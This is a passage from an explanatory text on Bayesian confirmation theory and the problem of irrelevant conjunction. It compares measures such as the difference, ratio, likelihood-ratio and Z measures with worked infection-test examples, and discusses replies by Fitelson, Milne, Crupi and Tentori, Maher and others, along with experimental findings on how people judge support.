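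### Why the bundle gains less

For d the proof takes three steps, using the product identity from the previous section:

1. Before the evidence, P(H∧X) = P(X|H) × P(H).
2. After it, under conditional irrelevance, P(H∧X|E) = P(X|H) × P(H|E).
3. Subtracting the first line from the second gives d for the bundle = P(X|H) × d for H.

If E confirms H, d for H is positive, so multiplying it by a number below 1 makes it smaller. For blood group O the result is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. For vaccination, which 20 per cent of infected patients have had, it is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The third line is Rosenkrantz's formula, which holds for any evidence that meets the condition, whether or not H entails that evidence. The formula also applies when more claims are added. If half of all infected patients with group O were born between January and June, and this makes no difference to the test, adding a birth date in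 those months to the blood-group bundle reduces the gain from 0.10 to 0.05.

The proof for l is longer, but the example shows why l is lower for the bundle. The top of the fraction is the same for both claims, because conditional irrelevance means that E is as probable given the bundle as given H. The bottom is the probability of E if the claim is false, which is higher for the bundle. H is false only of uninfected patients, who test positive 30 per cent of the time. The bundle is also false of infected patients with other blood groups, who test positive 90 per cent of the time. Including them raises the bottom from 0.3 to 0.525 and so lowers l.

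The score can drop much further on d than on l. Suppose X is true of only one infected patient in a thousand. The bundle's support then shrinks to 0.00025 on d, but is still about 1.5 on l. As the bundle gets rarer, the probability of E given that the bundle is false rises towards P(E), which is 0.6 here, without reaching it. So l for the bundle always stays above 0.9 / 0.6, the value of r for H. In the comet case, l is 7 for Newton's theory and about 2.5 for Newton's theory plus green cheese.

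This matters for the idea that people overlook the bundle's support because it is so small. That explanation is plausible on d, but on l, which Fitelson prefers, the comet's return multiplies the odds of the cheese bundle by about two and a half, and no choice of X would make that factor smaller. Sprenger points out that comparative replies of this kind show that the problematic claim gets less support, but not that it gets almost none.

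### Other measures

Brössel checked nine measures from the literature. They are d, r, l and the six below, which are worked out here for the infection example. The last two columns give the support for H and for the bundle, respectively.

| Proposed or defended by | Formula | H | H∧X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnap | P(H∧E) − P(H) × P(E) | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Christensen, Joyce | P(H\|E) − P(H\|not-E) | 0.625 | 0.25 |
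| Nozick | P(E\|H) − P(E\|not-H) | 0.6 | 0.375 |
| Kemeny and Oppenheim | Nozick's difference divided by the sum of the same two terms | 0.5 | about 0.26 |
| Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (the Z measure) | share of the distance from the prior to certainty | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Mortimer | P(E\|H) − P(E) | 0.3 | 0.3 |

On seven of the nine measures, the bundle always gets less support than H under Hawthorne and Fitelson's conditions. The exceptions are r, which divides P(E|H) by P(E), and Mortimer's measure, which subtracts P(E) from P(E|H). P(E) does not depend on the hypothesis, and conditional irrelevance makes E equally probable given H and given the bundle, so both measures give H and the bundle the same support.

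Anyone can invent more measures of either kind, so seven out of nine is not a proof. The conclusion of an argument about evidence changes with the formula, and nothing in probability theory determines which formula to use. Philosophers call this difficulty measure sensitivity. We can't resolve it by choosing the measure on which all the standard Bayesian arguments succeed, because Brössel shows that no measure makes four prominent ones all valid. The four include Earman's argument on irrelevant conjunction and one about the paradox of the ravens (the puzzle of whether a white shoe supports "all ravens are black").

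### The case for equal support

The ratio measure is not a straw man. Maher (2004), in *Bayesianism and Irrelevant Conjunction*, names Paul Horwich, Peter Milne and Theo Kuipers among its important advocates, and considers it a drawback of the weaker-support reply that it requires ruling r out. (Maher also complains that the reply merely softens the problem.)

Milne (1996), in *log[P(h/eb)/P(h/b)] Is the One True Measure of Confirmation*, set out five conditions that a measure of support should plausibly meet. In outline:

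1. The measure is positive when E raises the probability of H, negative when E lowers it, and zero otherwise.
2. It depends only on the probabilities of E, H and their logical combinations.
3. Other things being equal, support does not fall when H makes the evidence more probable, and does not rise when the evidence was more probable to begin with.
4. The support from two pieces of evidence depends in a regular way on the support from each in turn.
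5. If two hypotheses give E the same probability, E confirms them equally.

Milne proved that the logarithm of r is the only function that meets all five conditions, apart from details such as the choice of units. Taking the logarithm moves the neutral value from 1 to 0 and leaves every ranking unchanged. The fifth condition requires E to confirm H and H∧X equally, because conditional irrelevance means that both give E the same probability. Milne dismissed the demand for a different result and called the traditional problem of irrelevant conjunction a "wretched shibboleth", meaning a test that a measure has to pass before anyone will accept it. Fitelson agrees with Milne on one procedural point, that Earman's argument against r begs the question when irrelevant conjunction is the matter in dispute.

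*Milne's Argument for the Log-Ratio Measure* (Huber 2008) raises doubts about how much Milne's proof can support. Milne's third and fifth conditions compare P(E|H) with P(E). Huber rewrote them to compare P(E|H) with P(E|not-H), changed almost nothing else in the proof, and derived the logarithm of l as the only measure that satisfies them. In Huber's version, two hypotheses get equal support if they give E the same probability and their denials do too. The bundle and H give E the same probability, but their denials do not, because the denial of the bundle includes patients who are infected but have another blood group. Both sides therefore agree that support depends on P(E|H) and one other quantity, but disagree about which. Huber suggests reading both proofs as descriptions of what each measure tracks, which leaves open what we should care about.

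A practical consideration favours r. Strevens (2012), in *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, points out that scientists who agree on the likelihoods will agree on which theory's probability E multiplies by the largest factor, even if their priors differ. They may still disagree about which theory gains most by subtraction. Suppose one doctor thinks 40 per cent of infected patients are group O and another thinks 10 per cent are. From the same test, they will compute gains of 0.10 and 0.025 for the same bundle, but both will get 1.5 on r.

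### Pitts on irrelevance and the past

Milne argues from general conditions, while Pitts (2011), in *Irrelevant Conjunction and the Ratio Measure or Historical Skepticism*, defends the verdict about bundles directly. Most people think that seeing white swans should not make anyone more confident that all swans are white and all lions are brave. Pitts notes that the white swans don't support the claim about lions. On r, adding that claim doesn't lower the score either, and Pitts argues that this is the ideal result because an irrelevant claim should neither raise nor lower the score. On this view, a measure that gives the bundle a lower score is wrongly sensitive to the irrelevant claim about lions.

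Pitts then argues that if evidence never confirmed bundles with irrelevant parts, no present evidence would confirm any claim about the past. For example, a geologist finds a layer of ash and concludes that a volcano erupted nearby ten thousand years ago. We can split that conclusion into two claims: things now look as they would if there had been an eruption, and the past really was as it now appears. The ash bears on the first claim, but the second is an irrelevant addition because the ash would look the same whether or not that claim was true.

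That is a good argument against giving bundles no support, but less clearly one against giving them weaker support. Suppose the ash raises the probability of the first claim from 0.5 to 0.75, with the same likelihoods as in the infection test. On d, the eruption gains about 0.25 for someone who is 99 per cent sure that the past was as it appeared, and 0.0025 for someone who thinks this only 1 per cent likely. On l the scores are about 2.9 and 1.5, and on r both are 1.5. Pitts objects to measures that make the confirmation of history depend so strongly on a presumably subjective opinion about an irrelevant claim. But a defender of d can accept the dependence. The loss of support is tiny except for a person who thinks appearances almost always mislead about the past, and that person does learn less about volcanoes from a layer of ash. Using r would not change that person's final probability,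 which is 0.0075 on any measure.

Pitts concedes that even r is arguably not a good measure of confirmation for non-statistical hypotheses, where Bayes' theorem does not simply multiply the prior by a fixed factor. In the infection test, for example, a positive result multiplies the probability of infection by 1.5 when the prior is 0.5 and by about 2.9 when the prior is 0.01, although the test is the same and l is 3 in both cases.

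### Fitelson's reply

Fitelson has some sympathy for Milne's impatience with the traditional problem, because cases where H entails E are not very interesting for a theory of inductive support. But the measure r also gives equal support to H and to H conjoined with an irrelevant claim when H merely makes E probable, and Fitelson thinks defenders of r should take that failure more seriously.

It is hard to see why this should change their minds. In both the deductive and inductive cases, r gives H and the bundle equal support because E is equally probable given either one. Milne's fifth condition implies both results, so anyone who accepts it has already accepted them. Critics who find the inductive result wrong probably found the deductive one wrong too. The 2002 theorem shows that the disagreement extends to inductive cases, but it doesn't settle it.

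Arguments that do not involve bundles seem more promising, and Fitelson relies on several from other work. A simple one considers evidence that proves H, when H had a prior of 0.9. On r this evidence scores 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11, which is less than the 1.5 for the ordinary positive test. On l it scores infinitely high, because the evidence was impossible if H was false. If a measure of support should give conclusive evidence the top score, r fails, and so does d, on which the proof scores 0.1 and the positive test 0.25. This favors l, though the cheese bundle also keeps a fair amount of support on l.

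### Schurz's objections

Schippers and Schurz (2017), in *Genuine Coherence as Mutual Confirmation Between Content Elements*, call the weaker-support reply the strategy of "diminished confirmation". They regard the theorems as a real achievement and grant that the strategy may suit some cases of irrelevant conjunction. One of their two objections is that the strategy depends on which confirmation measure is used. Anyone who relies on it must first discredit the measure r, which has many prominent adherents, and Schippers and Schurz would prefer a solution that avoids the dispute about measures.

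Schippers and Schurz's other objection concerns bundles that contain the evidence itself. Let E be "grass is green", and let the bundle be E together with the doctrine of the Jehovah's Witnesses. The bundle entails E, so E confirms it. The weaker-support theorem still applies, with E in place of H, so the bundle gets less support than E does. But Schippers and Schurz think it should get none, because E makes the bundle more probable only by making one half of it certain, and doesn't make the other half any more probable.

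The same structure appears in a puzzle of Goodman's. Suppose every emerald observed so far has been green. One hypothesis is that all emeralds are green, and a rival is that the observed ones are green and all the rest are blue. Each is a bundle of the evidence and a claim about unobserved emeralds, so the evidence confirms both. Sprenger gives the usual Bayesian answer that it confirms the first more, because the first was more plausible to begin with and many measures give more support to the more plausible of two such hypotheses. Suppose the evidence had a probability of 0.5, the green hypothesis 0.4 and its rival 0.001. The green hypothesis rises to 0.8 and the rival to 0.002. The green hypothesis gains far more, but it is 400 times as probable as its rival both before and after the observations. The difference in support comes entirely from the priors, which is awkward if we hoped that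 the observations themselves would favor green over blue.

Schurz has a further objection, which uses a die. Someone rolls a fair die and reports that the number is even. Compare two claims:

- "It is 6."
- "It is 4 or 6, and it will rain tomorrow", where rain has a probability of 1/2 and no connection with the die.

The evidence raises the probability of the first claim from 1/6 to 1/3, and that of the second from 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 to 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. So both claims have d = 1/6, r = 2 and l = 2.5. Both also entail that the number is even, so for each claim, the probability that it is true along with the evidence is 1/6, and the probability that it is true without the evidence is 0. Any measure that meets Milne's second condition uses only those probabilities, so it must give the two claims the same score.

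The weaker-support theorem still holds here. Evidence d raises the probability of "it is 4 or 6" by 1/3, but raises the probability of the bundle that adds rain by only 1/6. However, the theorem only compares a bundle with its own first half. A low score could mean that the evidence weakly supports a single claim, or that it strongly supports one part of a bundle and is irrelevant to the rest. We can tell which by checking the parts separately. In this case, d doubles the probability of "4 or 6" from 1/3 to 2/3 and leaves the probability of rain at 1/2.

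Looking at the parts is hard because "it is 6" can be split too. It is equivalent to "it is even, and it is either 6 or odd", and the report lowers the probability of the second half from 2/3 to 1/3. Hardly anyone would call the second half a real part of "it is 6", but we need a rule to exclude it, and Schurz's notion of genuine confirmation depends on having such a rule.

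## What happens when the evidence counts against the hypothesis?

The weaker-support reply deals with evidence for H. The same arithmetic applies to evidence against H, where the result is harder to accept. Suppose the infection test comes back negative. Of the 1,000 patients in the example, 400 test negative, of whom 50 are infected and 350 are not. Of the 50 infected patients, 20 have blood group O.

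| Claim | Before | After a negative test | d | r | l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H: infection | 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.375 | 0.25 | about 0.14 |
| H∧X: infection and blood group O | 0.2 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.25 | about 0.21 |

On d, the negative result counts less than half as much against the bundle as against H. On l, a score below 1 means that the evidence counts against a claim, and the bundle's score is closer to 1 than H's, so the result again counts less against the bundle. Only r gives both claims the same score. So on d and l, someone whose hypothesis has failed a test can make the failure count less by adding a claim unrelated to the test.

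### Padding a failing hypothesis

Crupi and Tentori (2010), in *Irrelevant Conjunction*, present the case of unfavorable evidence as a new paradox and illustrate it with two invented scientists. Dr. Hardwork sympathizes with Dr. Cheap because new evidence counts against Dr. Cheap's hypothesis. Dr. Cheap is not worried, because the evidence counts less against that hypothesis when it is joined to another of his. Dr. Hardwork assumes that the second hypothesis must make the evidence less surprising, but it does not. Dr. Cheap then adds a third hypothesis, and the evidence counts even less against all three together.

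How far added claims can reduce the loss depends on the measure. Adding a birth date between January and June to the blood-group bundle, as in the previous section, halves the loss on d from 0.15 to 0.075, and enough further additions would bring it arbitrarily close to zero. On l the effect is limited, because the bundle's score rises towards 0.25, the value of r, but never reaches it.

Adding irrelevant claims does not make anything more believable. The bundle is still less probable than infection alone, and its probability fell by less only because it was lower to begin with. Dr. Cheap gets a better score, but that matters only if people use the score to judge how badly a theory has done.

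Evidence against a hypothesis can still support that hypothesis combined with certain other claims. Suppose that a tenth of infected patients are in the first days of the infection, and that the test misses half of those. (It must then miss about 6 per cent of the other infected patients to miss a tenth overall.) Of the 1,000 patients, 50 are in this early stage of infection, and 25 of them test negative. The negative result therefore raises the probability of "infected, at an early stage" from 0.05 to 25/400, or 0.0625. This addition helps because, unlike blood group, it makes a negative result much less surprising, which is what Dr. Hardwork asked for.

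### Two principles and eight measures

Crupi and Tentori state what Dr. Hardwork wants as two principles. Both assume conditional irrelevance and that H does not guarantee X.

- **No free support:** if E confirms H, then E also confirms the bundle, but less.
- **No free relief:** if E counts against H, then E counts against the bundle at least as much.

Their first theorem is that none of eight standard measures satisfies both principles. Seven of them are d, r, and the measures of Carnap, Christensen, Nozick, Kemeny and Oppenheim, and Mortimer from the earlier table. Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure is used in place of l, since the two always rank cases in the same order. The eighth, from the psychologist Lance Rips, is 1 − P(not-H|E) / P(not-H).

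The proof goes through the measures one at a time. The ratio measure and Mortimer's always score H and the bundle equally, so they satisfy no free relief but violate no free support. The other six satisfy no free support but violate no free relief. On d, the bundle's score is still P(X|H) times the score for H, which brings a negative score closer to zero. Carnap's measure is d times P(E), and Christensen's is d divided by P(not-E). Neither factor depends on the hypothesis, so the same holds for both measures.

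Rips's measure equals d divided by P(not-H). Adding X brings d closer to zero and increases the denominator, and both changes weaken the score. Nozick's measure divides P(E|H) − P(E), which is the same for H and the bundle, by that larger denominator. On l, the numerator is also the same for both claims, but the denominator falls from 0.7 to 0.475 because infected patients with other blood groups rarely test negative.

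Shortening the list of measures does not help, because each one fails individually. Returning to Fitelson's stricter condition of full independence does not help either, because the blood-group example already meets it.

### The Z measure

Crupi and Tentori's way out is to use a measure that is not among the eight:

- if E raises the probability of H, Z = [P(H|E) − P(H)] / [1 − P(H)];
- if E lowers it, Z = [P(H|E) − P(H)] / P(H).

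Z is d divided by the distance from the prior to certainty, measured up to 1 for favourable evidence and down to 0 for unfavourable evidence. Z is therefore the share of that distance that the evidence covers, which Crupi and Tentori describe as a relative reduction of uncertainty. If E leaves the probability unchanged, Z is 0.

| Claim | Z, positive test | Z, negative test |
|---|---|---|
| H: infection | 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5 | −0.375 / 0.5 = −0.75 |
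| H∧X: infection and blood group O | 0.10 / 0.8 = 0.125 | −0.15 / 0.2 = −0.75 |

A positive test raises the probability of infection half of the way to 1, but raises the probability of the bundle only an eighth of the way. A negative test lowers both probabilities three-quarters of the way to 0.

Crupi and Tentori's second theorem is that, under their conditions, Z is always lower for the bundle than for H when the evidence is favourable, and the same for both when it is unfavourable. Favourable evidence raises the bundle's probability by less than H's, and the bundle starts further from certainty, so it covers a smaller share of the distance. With unfavourable evidence, Z reduces to P(H|E) / P(H) − 1, or r − 1, and r is the same for H and the bundle.

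So Z works by behaving like Rips's measure when the evidence supports the hypothesis and like the ratio measure when it counts against it. Z has an independent origin, though this combination looks contrived. Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007), in *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support*, started from the idea that a theory of evidence should extend deductive logic. On this view, evidence that proves a hypothesis should score higher than any evidence that doesn't prove it, and evidence that refutes a hypothesis should score lower than any evidence that doesn't refute it. Of the eight measures, only Kemeny and Oppenheim's meets both conditions.

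Crupi and colleagues then repaired the other seven measures by dividing each score by the value its formula gives for conclusive evidence. For d, that value is 1 − P(H) when E proves H, which is 0.5 for infection. The positive test scores 0.25, so its repaired score is one half. Carnap's formula gives the positive test 0.15 and conclusive evidence P(E) × P(not-H), or 0.3, so the repaired score is again one half. All seven repaired measures are the same measure, Z. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had already considered Z in 1958 but preferred another measure, and in the 1970s MYCIN, an early medical expert system, used it as its "certainty factor".

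Crupi and colleagues also argue from symmetry. Drawing a jack proves that the card is a face card, but drawing a face card does not prove that it is a jack, so support should not always be equal in both directions. Refutation is equal in both directions, because an ace rules out a face card exactly as a face card rules out an ace. They conclude that counter-evidence should be symmetrical even when it is not conclusive. Of the measures they consider, only Z is symmetrical for counter-evidence but not for support. In the infection example, a negative result scores −0.75 against infection, and learning that the patient is infected scores −0.75 against a negative result. On l the two scores differ, at 1/7 and 1/6.

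### Letting padding weaken evidence in both directions

One could instead give up the "no free relief" principle. Crupi and Tentori credit Fitelson with suggesting that an irrelevant addition weakens the effect of the evidence, whether the evidence counts for or against the hypothesis. On a weak version of this suggestion, the bundle's score is never further from neutral than the score for H. All eight measures and Z satisfy that version, so it does not resolve anything. The strict version, which conflicts with Z, requires the bundle's score to be closer to neutral than the score for H. Anyone who accepts it must concede that Dr. Cheap's second argument is sound.

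Crupi and Tentori's third theorem is an argument against this strict version. It uses the requirement, which Fitelson calls "logicality", that a measure give its highest score when E entails H and its lowest when E refutes H. The argument is short:

1. Suppose E refutes H. Then P(E|H) = 0.
2. P(E|H∧X) is also 0, so every X meets the condition of conditional irrelevance.
3. E refutes the bundle too, so H and the bundle must both get the lowest score.
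4. The strict version says that the bundle's score must be milder than H's, which contradicts step 3.

The comet example shows why one might want the requirement. If the comet had not returned, and astronomers had been sure of the background facts, its absence would have refuted Newton's theory. With the earlier priors, d would have been −0.3 for the theory and −0.000001 for the theory plus green cheese. It is odd to say that an observation counts 300,000 times more against the first claim than the second when it proves both false. On Z, both claims score −1.

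But the theorem depends on the case of outright refutation, which defenders of the dilution view can exempt. Brössel restricts the rule to evidence that has some chance of occurring if H is true, and finds that l satisfies both the restricted rule and logicality. The exemption is well motivated, at least for l. If the infection test missed only one infected patient in a thousand, a negative result would score about 0.0014 for infection and 0.0023 for the bundle. As the test approaches perfection, both scores shrink to zero, the score l gives every refuted claim. So the third theorem counts against d but gives no reason to prefer Z to l.

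Logicality is open to question. Suppose one observation proves two claims, with priors of 0.01 and 0.99. Logicality requires them to get equal scores, although we learned far more about the first. Brössel proves that no measure can satisfy both logicality and a condition of Huber's, which requires the more informative of two claims to get the higher score when their final probabilities are close enough. Anyone who wants the score to measure how much we learned from the evidence has a reason to reject logicality, and with it the third theorem.

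### Criticism of Z

Fitelson, who prefers l, later argued against Z in a short paper, *A Problem for Confirmation Measure Z* (2021). In *A New Argument for the Likelihood Ratio Measure of Confirmation* (2015), Glass and McCartney raise an objection that bears directly on bundles. They propose that if two hypotheses make E equally probable, E should favour the one whose denial makes E less probable. Z follows this rule when E supports the hypotheses but not when E counts against them, which Glass and McCartney find strange.

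In the infection example, Glass and McCartney's rule requires what no free relief forbids. Infection and the bundle make a negative result equally probable, but the denial of the bundle makes it less probable than the denial of infection does, so by the rule the result must count less against the bundle than against infection. The rule therefore cannot persuade anyone who already agrees with Dr. Hardwork. Glass and McCartney defend it as a special case of the "weak likelihood principle", which James Joyce has written that any Bayesian account of evidence must include. However, Joyce gave two versions of the principle. Z satisfies the weaker one, which applies only when the favoured hypothesis makes E strictly more probable than the other hypothesis does and its denial makes E strictly less probable than the other's denial does. Z conflicts only with the stronger version, which allows a tie.

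The complaint about the switch is harder to answer. Pitts held that an irrelevant claim should make no difference to a score, and Z meets this condition for counter-evidence but not for support. Z also has an awkward consequence for claims joined by "or". It satisfies Crupi and colleagues' requirement that evidence count against a claim exactly as strongly as it supports the claim's denial. The negative test therefore supports "not infected" and "not infected, or not group O" equally, at 0.75 each. So on Z, adding an irrelevant claim with "and" weakens support, but adding one with "or" leaves it unchanged. Anyone who objects to an irrelevant addition softening the evidence against a bundle should at least wonder whether these weaker claims should keep full support.

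Glass and McCartney have another objection, taken from George Schlesinger, that doesn't involve bundles. In one case, engineers find a flaw in a type of aircraft that raises the chance of a crash on a given flight from one in a billion to one in a hundred. In the other, bad weather raises a soldier's chance of dying in a glider landing from 26 to 27 per cent. Most people would say that the flaw is much stronger evidence of a crash than the weather is of a death. On l, the flaw scores about 10 million and the weather about 1.05. On Z, the flaw scores about 0.010 and the weather about 0.0135, so the weather counts as the stronger evidence.

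Roche replies to Glass and McCartney in *Confirmation, increase in probability, and the likelihood ratio measure*. He first notes that l also breaks their rule when E refutes both hypotheses, though exempting such cases would fix this. His main reply is that "how much did E raise the probability of H?" has several legitimate readings, and that l is the wrong measure for each of the four he considers. On one reading, the question is how much of the distance to certainty the evidence covered. Roche compares evidence that raises a probability from 0.01 to 0.99 with evidence that raises one from about 0.0000004 to 0.01. The second rise leaves the hypothesis almost certainly false, yet l gives it the higher score, more than 20,000 against about 9,800. On Z, the first rise scores about 0.99 and the second about 0.01.

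Roche's second case has much the same structure as the aircraft case, but the two examples favor different measures. The aircraft flaw shifts the odds enormously, so l is right if we want to know how far the evidence should shift them. But the flaw brings us hardly any closer to certainty, and Z is right if that is what we want to measure. Roche accepts that there can be more than one good measure, but this also weakens the case for Z as the solution to Dr. Cheap's trick. Dr. Cheap can still truthfully say that the negative test shifts the odds of the bundle by a smaller factor than the odds of infection, even though it takes both the same share of the way to certain falsity.

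## Is the intuition behind the problem mistaken?

Maher thinks the intuition that E does not confirm the bundle is false. He therefore sees no need to reduce or excuse the bundle's support, which is what the replies so far have tried to do.

Maher objects to the weaker-support reply on two grounds. First, it works only if r is a bad measure, which r's advocates deny. Second, it leaves the original conflict in place. People feel that the comet's return gives no support to Newton's theory plus green cheese, and a theorem implying that it gives a little still contradicts them. Fitelson himself wrote that such theorems "soften the impact".

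### Maher's argument

Maher starts from Carnap's method of explication, which proposes a precise concept to replace a vague everyday one. A good replacement is similar to the original, simple, and useful for theorizing. The Bayesian definition, on which E confirms H when P(H|E) is greater than P(H), is a replacement of this kind.

Nobody can refute a definition, and the theorems about bundles follow from this one by proof. If there is a problem, then, it must be that the definition fits the everyday concept badly. The apparent misfit comes from a principle that many people find obvious:

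**If X is irrelevant to H and E, then E does not confirm H∧X.**

Whether the principle is true depends on what "confirm" means. According to Maher, Bayesians are trying to make precise the everyday concept of raising a claim's inductive probability, which is how likely the claim is, in the ordinary sense, given the evidence. This probability often has no exact number. The Bayesian formula seems designed for this concept, and both Jean Nicod and Carnap called it "confirmation".

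Two tosses of a fair coin then refute the principle. Let H be heads on the first toss and X be heads on the second. Learning that the first toss landed heads raises the probability of H and X together from 1/4 to 1/2, even though the second toss is irrelevant to the first.

In this example the evidence is H itself, and Schippers and Schurz object to bundles that contain their own evidence. The example also works without this feature. Suppose we don't see the first toss, but a friend who reports coin tosses correctly nine times in ten says it landed heads. The probability of two heads still rises, from 0.25 to 0.45.

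This argument avoids both of Maher's complaints. It doesn't need a measure of support, because it only concerns whether the probability goes up, and it leaves no intuition to accommodate. Anyone who accepts the coin example has to give up the principle, at least when "confirm" means "raise the probability of".

The argument does not settle how much support the bundle gets. But if nothing was wrong with confirming the bundle, the demand that it get less support than H is much less appealing. Theo Kuipers, whom Maher lists among the advocates of r, is committed to dropping that demand, because r gives H and the bundle equal support. Someone who agrees with Maher can still prefer d or l for other reasons. The bundle then gets less support than H, but as a by-product of the measure rather than as the solution to a problem.

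### What else people could mean

Maher's conclusion holds only if people who find the principle obvious take "confirms" to mean "raises the probability of". They may mean something else. Maher thinks that in both ordinary language and science, E confirms H only if H is highly probable given E.

The principle would still fail on that reading. Suppose that "confirmed" means "at least 90 per cent probable", that the comet's return leaves Newton's theory with a probability of 0.95, and that Coulomb's law is independent of Newton's theory and has a probability of 0.99. Their conjunction then has a probability of about 0.94, so it counts as confirmed although Coulomb's law is irrelevant to comets. The conjunction with green cheese falls below the threshold because the claim about cheese is absurd. A plausible claim about the price of tea would be just as irrelevant, but its conjunction with Newton's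 theory could reach the threshold.

The principle is easier to defend if evidence confirms a claim only when it raises the probability of each of the claim's parts. Under full independence, E does not change the probability of X, so on this view E does not confirm the bundle. Maher attributes the view to Goodman and the philosopher Ken Gemes, but he thinks that raising the probability of each part is neither necessary nor sufficient for confirmation.

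Maher argues that the Bayesian definition of confirmation is good if it is meant to make "raises the probability of" precise. If Bayesians are trying to capture some other concept, Maher thinks the definition is bad and they should explain why they keep it. The first option is clearly better for a Bayesian, but it has a drawback that Maher doesn't dwell on. By Maher's own account of ordinary usage, a scientist who says that an observation confirmed a theory means something the Bayesian definition does not capture.

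The term "evidential support" is also ambiguous. Philosophers use it more or less interchangeably with "confirmation", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and the cheese example sounds just as bad in those terms. Few people would say that the comet's return is evidence for Newton's theory and a cheese moon. Some of the oddity may come from English grammar. "Evidence for A and B" can mean evidence for the single claim that both are true, or evidence for A and also evidence for B. Bayesians agree that the sentence about the comet is false on the second reading.

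### Is the bundle worth pursuing?

A later reply says that Maher's argument is inconclusive because it never identifies the concept behind the intuition. The reply proposes that when people balk at the bundle, they are asking whether the evidence shows it to be worth pursuing, not whether the evidence raised its probability or whether it is now highly probable. On this view, the apparent paradox comes from confusing worthiness of pursuit with probability-raising.

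The idea of pursuit comes from Laudan, who distinguished two contexts in which scientists appraise theories. As Fischer explains in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, scientists in the context of acceptance choose a theory to treat as if it were true, for example when they decide whether a drug is safe enough to give to a trial volunteer. In the context of pursuit, they choose what to work on. Laudan observed that they often pursue theories that are "patently less acceptable, less worthy of belief, than their rivals".

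The proposal divides pursuit into two phases, each with its own Bayesian definition. A hypothesis with an irrelevant part is not a candidate for the first phase. Testing a hypothesis often makes sense only as part of pursuing it, so nobody would get as far as asking how a test bears on the bundle. This fits scientific practice well, since astronomers don't propose projects that combine a hypothesis about gravity with an unrelated claim.

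It is less clear that worthiness of pursuit behaves as the intuition requires once the evidence comes in. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, develop the view that a scientific idea's promise depends on a trade-off between its benefits and costs. Nyrup, in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, also judges pursuit by its consequences. Both draw on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's work on the economy of research.

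A simple version of such a trade-off multiplies the probability of a claim by the benefit of establishing it, then subtracts the cost of the work. Suppose investigating H costs 2 units and yields a benefit of 10 if H is true. Investigating the bundle costs 3 and yields 11 only if both parts are true. The probabilities are the same as in the infection example.

| Project | Expected net gain before E | Expected net gain after E |
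|---|---|---|
| H | 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 | 0.75 × 10 − 2 = 5.5 |
| H∧X | 0.2 × 11 − 3 = −0.8 | 0.3 × 11 − 3 = 0.3 |

The evidence has turned the bundle from a losing project into a slightly profitable one. So the original problem reappears, because on this model E makes the bundle more worth pursuing even though X is irrelevant. The same will happen on any account where a more probable hypothesis is better to work on, other things being equal.

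Nobody with these options should choose the bundle. Investigating H alone is worth 5.5, and investigating X alone would cost 1 and bring in 0.4 on average, so it is better to study H and leave X out. That is a good reason to exclude bundles from the list of candidates, but it applies before E arrives and whatever E turns out to be, whereas the intuition was about how the comet's return affects the bundle.

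Whether a theory is well supported and whether it is worth pursuing are also separate questions in cases without bundles. Laudan argued that poorly supported theories can be worth working on. Strong evidence can also make further work on a theory less worthwhile, because there is less left to find out. Someone who says that the comet's return confirmed Newton's theory is usually not recommending that astronomers spend more time testing it.

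On this proposal, Maher is right on the main point, that E raises the probability of the bundle and that the Bayesian definition captures this correctly. The proposal adds a possible source of the equivocation that Maher's argument allowed for. This is a hypothesis about what people have in mind, so it is a question for psychology.

### How people judge support

In 2007 Katya Tentori, Vincenzo Crupi, Nicolao Bonini and Daniel Osherson tested which confirmation measures match people's judgements of support. As Crupi and colleagues describe it, the experimenters secretly picked one of two urns at random for each of 26 participants. Urn A held 30 black balls and 10 white ones, and urn B held 15 black and 25 white. The participant saw ten balls drawn without replacement. After each draw, the participant judged how strongly the ball affected the hypothesis that the urn was A and the hypothesis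 that it was B.

A run of draws can distinguish the measures because they give different results on whether later draws are stronger evidence than earlier ones. Suppose the first two balls are black, so the probability of urn A rises from 0.5 to 0.667 and then to 0.806. On d, the second ball is weaker evidence than the first (0.139 against 0.167). On l it is slightly stronger (2.07 against 2), and on Z it is clearly stronger (0.42 against 0.33).

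In the original analysis, Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure, which ranks cases in the same order as l, predicted the judgements better than several rivals, including d. Crupi and colleagues then used the same data to test Z and the other standard measures. The figures below are correlations between each measure's predictions and a participant's ten judgements, averaged over participants; 1 would be a perfect match.

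| Predictor | Urn A | Urn B |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.756 | 0.775 |
| Kemeny and Oppenheim | 0.740 | 0.754 |
| Nozick | 0.730 | 0.745 |
| Mortimer | 0.628 | 0.588 |
| r | 0.619 | 0.557 |
| Christensen | 0.594 | 0.613 |
| Carnap | 0.586 | 0.605 |
| d | 0.573 | 0.589 |
| Rips | 0.549 | 0.631 |
| Posterior probability | 0.488 | 0.508 |

Posterior probability did worst, so the participants were not just reporting how likely each urn was. Z did best, but its lead over Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure was not statistically reliable for urn A and only borderline for urn B.

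The difference between those two measures affects how plausible it is that people overlook the bundle's support because it is so small. With the earlier figures for the comet, Z gives Newton's theory about 0.64 and the theory plus green cheese 0.0000015. Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure gives them 0.75 and about 0.43. If people's judgments follow Z, they could easily take the bundle's support for zero, but if they follow Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure, they should notice it. An experiment on 26 people with two urns, and no conjunctions, can't establish which measure people follow when they judge bundles.

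In *Judging the probability of hypotheses versus the impact of evidence*, Tentori, Chater and Crupi (2016) asked people to judge both the probability of hypotheses and the impact of evidence on them, using the same materials. People judged impact more accurately, and more consistently over time, than probability. This makes it a little harder to dismiss an intuition about support as a mistake.

But what people call support may not be a function of probabilities. All the usual measures depend only on the probabilities of E, H and their combinations, which was the second of Milne's conditions. Tentori, Crupi and Osherson (2007), in *Determinants of confirmation*, showed that people sometimes violate this condition. They also found, in *Second-order probability affects hypothesis confirmation*, that judged support depends on how uncertain people are about the probabilities. In Schurz's die example,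 any measure of the usual type must give "it is 6" and "it is 4 or 6, and it will rain tomorrow" the same score. People who feel a difference between the two may be using a concept that no such measure could match. They would then not be making a mistake about probability, though it would still be unclear what the concept is.

### Do people mistake support for probability?

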